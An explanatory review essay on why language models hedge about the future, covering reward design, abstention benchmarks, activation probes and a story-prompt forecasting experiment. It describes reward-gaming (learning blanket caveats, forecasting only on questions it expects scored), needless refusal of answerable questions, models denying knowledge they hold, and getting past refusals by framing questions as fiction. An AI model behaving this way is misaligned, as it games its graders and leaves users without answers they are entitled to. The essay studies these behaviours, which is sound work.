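When marks are tied, the model could keep giving good probabilities and add a caveat, but training doesn't reward it for getting the probabilities right. Reinforcement learning favours answers with above-average rewards. Early in training, some answers have a caveat and others don't, so the model learns to include one on all 100 questions. Once every answer has a caveat, all of them earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour a good probability over a bad one.

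A small average penalty on specific numbers is then enough to train the model to stop giving them. Suppose the developer can score one question in ten against a real outcome, using the Brier score, and leaves the other nine to the caveat-checking grader. Giving the true probabilities beats a constant 0.5 by 0.125 on the scored questions, which is 0.0125 averaged over all of them. If the grader takes a full point off one in every 70 answers that give a specific number, perhaps because the number looks overconfident, the average loss is 0.9 × 1/70, or about 0.0129, so the constant answer earns more reward. This assumes that both rewards use the same scale and that the model can't tell which questions the developer will score. If it can tell, it may learn to forecast on those and give the stock phrase on the rest.

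This account shows how a stock phrase can arise, but it doesn't establish that any particular company's graders behave this way. A good rubric would break the tie.

### Why questions about the future invite it

A developer training a model in October 2026 must wait more than a year to score a forecast for the end of 2027 against the outcome, and by then the model may no longer be in use. Until then, a grader can judge only whether the reasons make sense, the number looks plausible, and the tone is suitably careful. Tone is the easiest of these for a grader to judge and for a model to learn.

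This also explains how one model could be overconfident on some questions and overcautious on others. The usual tests ask questions with known answers, such as a person's birthday, and reward guessing. They leave out questions that have no answer yet, such as who will win next year's election, so graders judge those responses on style instead. If those graders prefer caution, the same training could produce invented birthdays and empty answers about the election.

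Events after the cutoff can make this problem worse, because a grader may treat them as if they hadn't happened yet. If "I can't know that" earns full marks for both last month's election and next year's, the reward doesn't teach the model that the user could look up last month's result. A better reward would require a source for last month's election and an estimate for next year's.

A language model used as a grader has its own knowledge cutoff. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5 Thinking graded the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the grader has no search tool and the rubric doesn't supply the facts, it may mark a correct statement about events after its cutoff as fabricated. Training on those grades could teach a newer model to withhold what it has learned about those events.

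### The internal signal for "I can't answer"

Training can teach a model to decline the right questions only if its activations differ on those questions. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a difference in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They gave the models maths problems with a deliberate flaw, such as a missing number, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

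The models often failed to do so. Some invented the missing information, in one case a handling charge of $9.99. Others kept returning to the flaw until they ran out of tokens. When the researchers interrupted these models and asked for an immediate answer, they could correctly decline more than half of the problems at some point in their reasoning. They could often also explain what was wrong with the problem, which makes it less likely that they declined by luck.

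The researchers then trained a simple linear classifier to tell solvable from unsolvable problems by the activations. If *x* is the vector of activations and *θ* a vector of learned weights, the classifier's estimate is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*θ* · *x*)).

Liu and colleagues averaged this estimate over the tokens produced so far. By the end of the reasoning, the average classified more than 80 percent of the problems correctly for most of the models. They used this signal to decide when to steer a model towards declining to answer.

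| Model | Declined unsolvable problems | With intervention | Correct on solvable problems | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

The last two columns changed little, whereas a program that simply made the models decline more often would have made their answers to solvable problems much worse. The signal therefore contains useful information about when to decline.

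It is less clear whether, as the paper's title implies, the models have a separate internal judgement that they fail to act on. The activations come from the model's reasoning, so if the model has just written "maybe the problem lacks sufficient information", they will reflect those words. That could be part of why the classifier improves as the reasoning goes on. A classifier can also pick up information in a network that the network itself doesn't use.

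A model can fail to say "I don't know" even when it has the information to say so, but it can also say it when it has the answer. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 often denied knowing economic figures and then picked the right ones.

Liu and colleagues did not test questions about dates, and their signal might not carry over. An unsolvable maths problem has a flaw that a careful reader can find in the text, whereas a model lacks the answer to "Who won the election in June 2026?" only because its training text ended too early. For an open question about 2027, the model may know enough to make a good estimate, but a signal that responded only to the absence of a recorded answer would make it decline.

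## When a model says it cannot know the future, is that judgement or a stock phrase?

A model that replies "nobody can know that yet" may have judged the outcome to be very uncertain, or it may have learned to attach those words to anything that mentions a future year. We can't tell which from a single reply, but we can by comparing its replies to related questions. The experiments closest to this suggest that much of this caution is habit, though most of them used questions that aren't about the future or models that are now several years old.

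### How to tell them apart

A model's reply that it cannot know the future shows judgement if it depends on the kind of question the user is asking, and is a stock phrase if it is triggered by words such as "will" or "2050". Unanswerable questions about the future usually contain such words, so a useful test needs answerable questions that contain them or unanswerable ones that don't.

| | Settled, and in the training text | Open, or possibly changed since the cutoff |
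|---|---|---|
| Wording points to the future | Which country will host the 2032 Summer Olympics? | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| Ordinary wording | Which country hosted the 2012 Summer Olympics? | Who is France's finance minister? |

In 2021, Australia won the right to host the 2032 Games, so a model should name it as the host. For 2050, it should say that no host has been chosen yet and offer likely candidates. For the finance minister, it should give the latest name it knows and the date of its information. A model that reacts only to wording would hedge on both questions in the top row and answer both in the bottom row without hedging.

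If a model's caution reflects judgement, it should also stay the same when the question is rephrased. A model that calls an election too close to predict should still do so when the user asks for a table of results or a yes-or-no answer. But its caution should change with the date. For a June election, the model should give an estimate if the prompt gives the date as May, and direct the user to the result if the prompt gives it as July. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume an earlier month, its caution depended on that date rather than on what it could recall.

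Finally, a model's caution should agree with the probabilities it gives when someone asks for them. If a model gives an event the probability *p*, and *p* is right, its expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*),

which is 0.25 at 50 percent and about 0.01 at 99 percent. This measures how open the question is by the model's own estimate, and hedging in ordinary conversation should rise and fall with it. If the model writes "it's impossible to say" in both cases, the words reveal nothing about its estimate. The probabilities must also be reasonably accurate, because a model that hedged on everything and called everything 50 percent would be perfectly consistent.

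### Twenty sets of questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on whether a model's caution depends on the kind of question. It collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tests 20 models on them. Some questions have answers that nobody knows, and others have answers that may have changed since the models were trained. The rest contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or leave out information the model would need.

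Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. The datasets also contain answerable questions, so they can also be used to measure precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a sample of the benchmark in which 3,678 of 8,220 questions are unanswerable. On that sample, a model that declined every question would have a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 45 percent.

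Models did best on questions with no known answer. Recall was close to perfect on one set of these, Known Unknowns, but close to zero on a set of medical questions with the patient's details removed. Model size hardly mattered, as Llama 3.1's average recall was 0.66 with 8 billion weights and 0.68 with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models struggle with every kind of unanswerable question except those with unknown answers. Their figures for the small Llama model support this conclusion less clearly.

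| Kind of question | Recall, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Answer may have changed since training | 0.95 |
| Unclear what the user means | 0.82 |
| Answer unknown to anyone | 0.79 |
| Matter of opinion | 0.73 |
| Context lacks necessary details | 0.69 |
| False premise | 0.53 |

This model did best on stale questions, though the result is unstable. On a smaller version of the benchmark, with 100 questions per dataset, its recall on stale questions was only 0.74.

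On FreshQA, a set of questions about current affairs, models with higher accuracy tended to have lower abstention recall, meaning they declined a smaller share of the questions they should have declined. This suggests that more knowledgeable models may be more likely to state an old fact as current. But the scoring could produce some of this pattern by itself, because a model that answers every question with "I don't have current information" gains recall on questions whose answers have changed and loses accuracy on those whose answers haven't.

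The labels also penalise sensible caution. The researchers compared versions of FreshQA from 28 October and 18 December 2024, and marked a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed in between. No model could know which answers had changed in those seven weeks. If each answer had a 10 percent chance of changing, a careful model would add a caveat to all of them, and its precision would be about 10 percent. A model whose training ended in 2023 would also lose precision for adding caveats to answers that changed between then and October 2024. Post-training lowered precision on stale questions for one family of models, which may have become needlessly cautious or merely more careful.

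### What training changed

Ai2 has published its Tülu 3 models at each stage of post-training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could track abstention across the stages. The models first go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check.

| Stage | 8B: recall | 8B: accuracy | 70B: recall | 70B: accuracy |
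|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Preference training | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Most of the 8B model's improvement came during preference training, while the 70B model improved during both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Supervised fine-tuning made the 8B model much worse at noticing missing context, which cancelled its gains on other questions. Reinforcement learning then lowered recall by one or two points. The gains may also not reflect judgement, because the Tülu training data include examples from CoCoNot, the source of several of the benchmark's datasets, so the models had practised on questions much like the ones in the test.

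Training for long step-by-step reasoning reduced recall far more. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. Recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 for a DeepSeek R1 model based on Llama 3.3, and from 0.71 to 0.43 for s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5. The paper reports the average drop as 24 percent, but it is 24 percentage points. The relative drops were 30 and 39 percent.

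The model s1.1, given only the question "How many bolts in total does it take?", treated it as being about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. When Liu and colleagues interrupted models working on flawed maths problems, the models gave "I don't know" with less confidence in the cases where they later failed to decline.

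Two pairs of models are too few to show that reasoning always has this effect. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 0.66, but it had no ordinary version for comparison. Later work gives the finding some support. *PhantomBench* (2026) lists a 2026 study by Li and Ng as agreeing with it, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that stronger reasoning models are not consistently better with unanswerable questions.

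A system prompt describing when to abstain led both ordinary and reasoning models to decline more of the questions they should decline, without much of a drop in the share of refusals that were correct. But the prompt also instructs the model to write "I don't know" rather than guess when there isn't enough evidence for a definite answer, so a model that followed it literally would never make a forecast.

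### What counts as abstaining

Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether each reply was an abstention. On a test sample of about 150 replies, its verdicts matched the human labels 88 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a drop of 24 points, but the difference between scores of 0.69 and 0.71 means little. The judging prompt also included the correct label for each question, with a warning that it might be noisy. This could have biased the verdicts towards the label and made the models look better than they were.

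For questions about the future, the definition of abstention matters more than the judge's errors. Under the judge's instructions, a reply counts as an abstention if it sufficiently expresses uncertainty, and so does an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the knowledge cutoff. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with questions about videos, has the opposite rule and counts "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer.

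AbstentionBench therefore has the same weakness as a grader that only checks for a caveat. It would probably count both "the future is uncertain" and a carefully explained forecast of 70 percent as abstentions, so even a perfect score on its questions about the future would not distinguish a good forecaster from a model that repeats one memorised sentence.

### Do the questions give themselves away?

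The near-perfect score on Known Unknowns may simply be because the wording of such questions makes them easy to recognise. For example, the benchmark's question "Which country will host 2050 Olympics?" contains both "will" and a distant year. If so, stale questions would be harder because they look like ordinary ones.

This seems partly right. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks typically build unanswerable questions without matching them to answerable ones. The two groups can then differ in style, and a model could learn to react to that. The format of a question also seems to matter. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the background from several sets of maths and science problems. Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 0.91 on school maths problems that asked for a free answer, but 0.70 and 0.53 on two sets with multiple-choice options. The subjects differ too, so the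 options may not be the only cause. Still, a list of options suggests that one of them is right, which can make missing information less obvious than it is in a bare question like "how many bolts".

The claim that stale questions carry no cues is weaker. One of the benchmark's examples asks for the "current" audience score of the "most recent" season of a television series. Such words are strong cues, which may be why Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.95. They also appear in questions whose answers have not changed, so responding to them would raise recall and lower precision. Precision did fall in the Tülu models, though the labels could also explain that.

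Matched questions avoid much of this problem. *Load-Bearing Context* turns solvable language puzzles into unsolvable ones by deleting a single example. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight current models on the same multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with and without the correct option.

When the correct option was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2 percent of questions. The Gemini models abstained on about 6 percent, the Claude models on 36 to 49 percent, and ChatGPT Astra on 63 percent. Removing the correct option raised these rates by only 5 points on average. The two largest increases, 11.1 points for Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, were the only statistically significant ones. Terra's rate rose by no more than 10.8 points from zero, so it must still have chosen a wrong option on at least 89 percent of questions.

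A model's general readiness to abstain therefore mattered far more than whether the question had a correct option. This looks like habit, though a lack of knowledge could also explain it. A model that lacks the answer can't detect that the correct option is missing, so it should abstain whether or not that option is there. Astra's 63 percent is excessive only if it could have answered many of those questions. This explanation doesn't fit Terra, which nearly always answered when every option was wrong.

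Refusing every question about events after the cutoff also has a drawback, because models get some of them right. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes questions based on web pages published after its models' stated cutoffs. Without search, gpt-oss-120b attempted most of these questions and scored 19.8 percent, the highest of any model. Some of that score may come from lucky guesses or from facts that predate the pages. A model with good judgement would try to identify the fifth it can get right and decline the rest. In the same test, 32.4 percent of replies without search denied the premise of the question, which is not a cautious reply.

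### Reasons that models give for declining

The reason a model gives for declining to answer could help distinguish judgement from habit, since a specific reason is harder to produce by rote. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 replies in which models had declined to answer after training that penalised mistakes. In 59 percent, the stated reason was a lack of time or effort, with phrases such as "Given the time constraints". In another 23 percent, it was that the problem was too hard. Only 14 percent described reasoning that had run into a contradiction or an invalid case.

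Models trained with small penalties tended to say that they were short of time, while those trained with large penalties tended to say that the problem was difficult. Language models have no clock, so the excuse about time looks borrowed from people. The wording was similar whether declining had avoided a mistake or had meant skipping a question that models trained with smaller penalties often got right. So at least in this small sample, the stated reason was a poor guide to whether the caution was justified.

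That doesn't rule out something better underneath. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) starts from the difference between a model's average activations on the two kinds of question:

*v* = average(unanswerable) − average(answerable).

The researchers used directions of this kind to recognise unanswerable questions, and their method carried over to new datasets better than existing methods. The signal is therefore less likely to reflect only the wording of one dataset. Pushing the activations along the chosen direction also made the model abstain. However, the experiments mostly used questions about a supplied passage, where "unanswerable" means that the passage lacks the answer. Like the signal that Liu and colleagues found, this one might not carry over to open questions about the future.

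### The Oscars experiment

The best-known attempt to get past a model's refusal to predict dates from 2023. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on events of 2022, after the models' stated training data ended in September 2021. They asked some questions directly and hid others in requests for fiction. Two research assistants, using separate accounts, each entered every prompt 50 times, giving 100 trials per prompt.

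For the March 2022 Academy Awards, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked who was most likely to win. The other prompt listed the same nominees and asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television and the presenter announces the winner at the end. The table shows how often each model named the actual winner.

| Award and winner | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
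|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actor: Will Smith | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Best Actress: Jessica Chastain | at most 32% | at most 31% | 13% | 42% |
| Supporting Actor: Troy Kotsur | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Supporting Actress: Ariana DeBose | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
| Best Picture: *CODA* | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

Much of the difference for GPT-4 came from replies that named nobody or several people. Asked directly about Best Actor, it declined in almost half the trials and gave several names in 26 percent. It named a single person only 26 times, and 19 of those (73 percent) were Will Smith. If it had named one person in every trial and picked Smith at the same rate, he would have come up 73 times. About 54 of the 78 points that the story added can therefore be attributed to the model naming one person, and the other 24 to a stronger preference for Smith.

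Best Actress was different because the story format changed which nominee GPT-4 chose, as well as getting it to choose one. When GPT-4 gave one name directly, it chose Chastain about 22 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from random guessing among five nominees. In stories, it chose her 42 percent of the time.

The models' refusals were even clearer on questions about the economy. When asked directly to predict inflation, unemployment and growth for mid-2022, both models declined in all 100 trials. But both supplied numbers when asked for a speech in which Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, reads out the past year's monthly figures.

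### Did the refusals hide real foresight?

Pham and Cunningham conclude that the model underlying the consumer product is a powerful predictor. They suspect that OpenAI made ChatGPT less likely to make predictions because its terms of use restrict uses such as financial advice and gambling. They also mention that storytelling might help the model predict, and admit that they can't separate the two explanations.

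The results do show that GPT-4 didn't refuse simply because it had no answer to give. With the same list of nominees, it named a winner almost every time when the task was fiction, so its caution depended on how the request was phrased. That is not necessarily inconsistent, since a novelist can honestly say "I have no idea who will win" and then write a scene with a winner in it because the story needs one. Asking GPT-4 for a probability for each nominee would have tested for inconsistency more directly, but the experiment didn't do that.

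It is harder to say whether the stories contained foresight. Both prompts included the nominees, which were announced after September 2021, and this narrowed the choices to five, or ten for Best Picture. That can't explain the gap between the two prompts, but it makes the correct answers less impressive.

GPT-4 may also have seen some text from after its stated cutoff. Pham and Cunningham tested this by asking about winning lottery numbers, a college basketball tournament and the highest-grossing films of early 2022, and the models failed every time. These failures make extensive later knowledge unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the models saw no later text at all, because a small amount could easily mention a famous award and leave out a lottery number. OpenAI kept the training data secret, so outsiders couldn't check.

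The 100 trials are 100 samples of one model's answer to one question, and the award had only one outcome. If GPT-4 assigned Kotsur a 60 percent chance and always wrote the most likely ending, he would win in every story, so a unanimous answer doesn't show that the model is calibrated. GPT-3.5's stories also mostly agreed on a winner even when they were wrong. In 83 percent of them, the supporting actor's award went to J. K. Simmons, and in 69 percent Best Actress went to Olivia Colman, but both lost.

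In GPT-4's favour, the name it chose most often was right for all four acting awards, which would happen one time in 625 by random guessing. But a film critic with the same list of nominees and press coverage from September 2021 would also do much better than chance, and the paper doesn't include that comparison.

The economic stories look less like hidden knowledge. In GPT-4's stories with Powell as the speaker, the middle 90 percent of inflation figures for October 2021, one month after the cutoff, ranged from 2.5 to 6.25 percent. The range was about as wide at eleven months, whereas a real forecast should become less certain further ahead. In eight of the months, actual inflation fell among the outliers. Changing the speaker to an unnamed economics professor made the figures worse. Adding news of Russia's invasion of Ukraine made them lower and less accurate.

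GPT-4 did better on unemployment. Its figures for Powell were close together, and their range included the true rate in every month. But unemployment had already been falling in 2021, and extending that trend would have produced much the same numbers.

### A closer look at stories

If asking for fiction generally drew better forecasts from models, later models should also do better with it. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested this on 12 models with 334 Metaculus questions, all from after the models' stated cutoffs. The direct prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster and asked for a probability. The story prompt asked for a script, set on the day the question was resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome. Both prompts included the same news summaries.

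Stories worsened the median forecasts of 11 of the 12 models. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 0.135 to 0.199, and that of DeepSeek-V3 rose from 0.180 to 0.269, which is worse than answering 50 percent every time. The score of GPT-4o, the model in the test most closely related to GPT-4, rose from 0.188 to 0.194, well within the margin of error. On a separate set of 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news before the outcomes were known, stories produced worse forecasts for 10 of the 12 models.

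Lu did not replicate the Oscars experiment exactly. She supplied news, asked for probabilities, and stressed that the two experts were never wrong, which may have distorted the forecasts. The most important difference is that the direct prompt already produced forecasts. The only refusals Lu reports came from the two DeepSeek models, on nine questions about China and Taiwan, and she attributes them to censorship. The results therefore fit a modest reading of the Oscars experiment, that a story helps only when the model would otherwise decline to answer.

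Lu's calibration results also bear on whether models' cautious wording matches the probabilities they give. With the direct prompt, the models were typically overconfident, especially about events they rated as likely, so their percentages do not obviously show a lack of confidence about the future. With the story prompt, however, two Claude models gave about 50 percent to events that happened about 80 percent of the time.

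### Who counts needless hedging?

A model hedges needlessly about the future when it could give a useful estimate but doesn't, or when it presents something nearly certain as doubtful. Nobody seems to have directly measured how often current models do this, partly because of how researchers build their tests.

Forecasting tests usually don't let a model answer that it cannot know the future. The prompt in *FutureWorld* (2026), a forecasting benchmark and training environment, includes the instruction "Do not say 'I cannot predict the future.'" Its developers presumably expected some models to say this. Because the prompt forbids the phrase, the results can't show how often models would otherwise have used it.

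Abstention tests tend to reward models for saying they cannot know the future. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes a case in which the supplied text gives last quarter's sales as $10 million, the user asks about next quarter's, and the expected response is a refusal. Refusing is defensible for a system that may only repeat what is in its documents, but a sales manager would expect to hear "around $10 million, unless your sales are seasonal" and would find a refusal useless.

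The leading forecasting systems of 2026 show that models can produce good probabilities when a prompt requires them, but not how the same models answer an ordinary user who asks whether to expect a recession.

### Does a fixed caveat still protect people?

A standard warning may be justified even if no judgement lies behind it. Many users don't know that a model's knowledge has an end date. Models are also poor at recognising their own gaps, so if they gave a warning only when they noticed one, they would omit it in some of the cases where it matters most. And a model can't tell which facts have changed since its cutoff, so it can be right to attach the same caveat to every fact that might have.

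A caveat attached to every answer, right or wrong, can't help a user decide which ones to doubt. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers are wrong, that checking an answer takes the user 1 unit of effort, and that relying on a wrong one wastes 5.

| Caveats | Answers checked | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the user trusts everything | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| On every answer, and the user checks everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
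| On 27 wrong and 14 right answers, and the user checks those | 41 | 3 | 56 |
| On every answer, and the user ignores them | 0 | 30 | 150 |

Both sides are partly right in this example. The fixed caveat helps a user who would otherwise have trusted everything, if it prompts them to check. A selective caveat helps almost twice as much, even though it misses three errors and raises 14 false alarms. The fixed caveat stops helping once the user stops reading it, which seems likely after a hundred identical warnings.

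A stock warning such as "this may have changed, look it up" is useful for events after the model's training cutoff, because the reader can check them. It doesn't help with open questions about the future, which can't be looked up. Someone deciding whether to take a fixed-rate mortgage has to act on some view of where interest rates are going, and a warning that rates are unpredictable doesn't help them form one.
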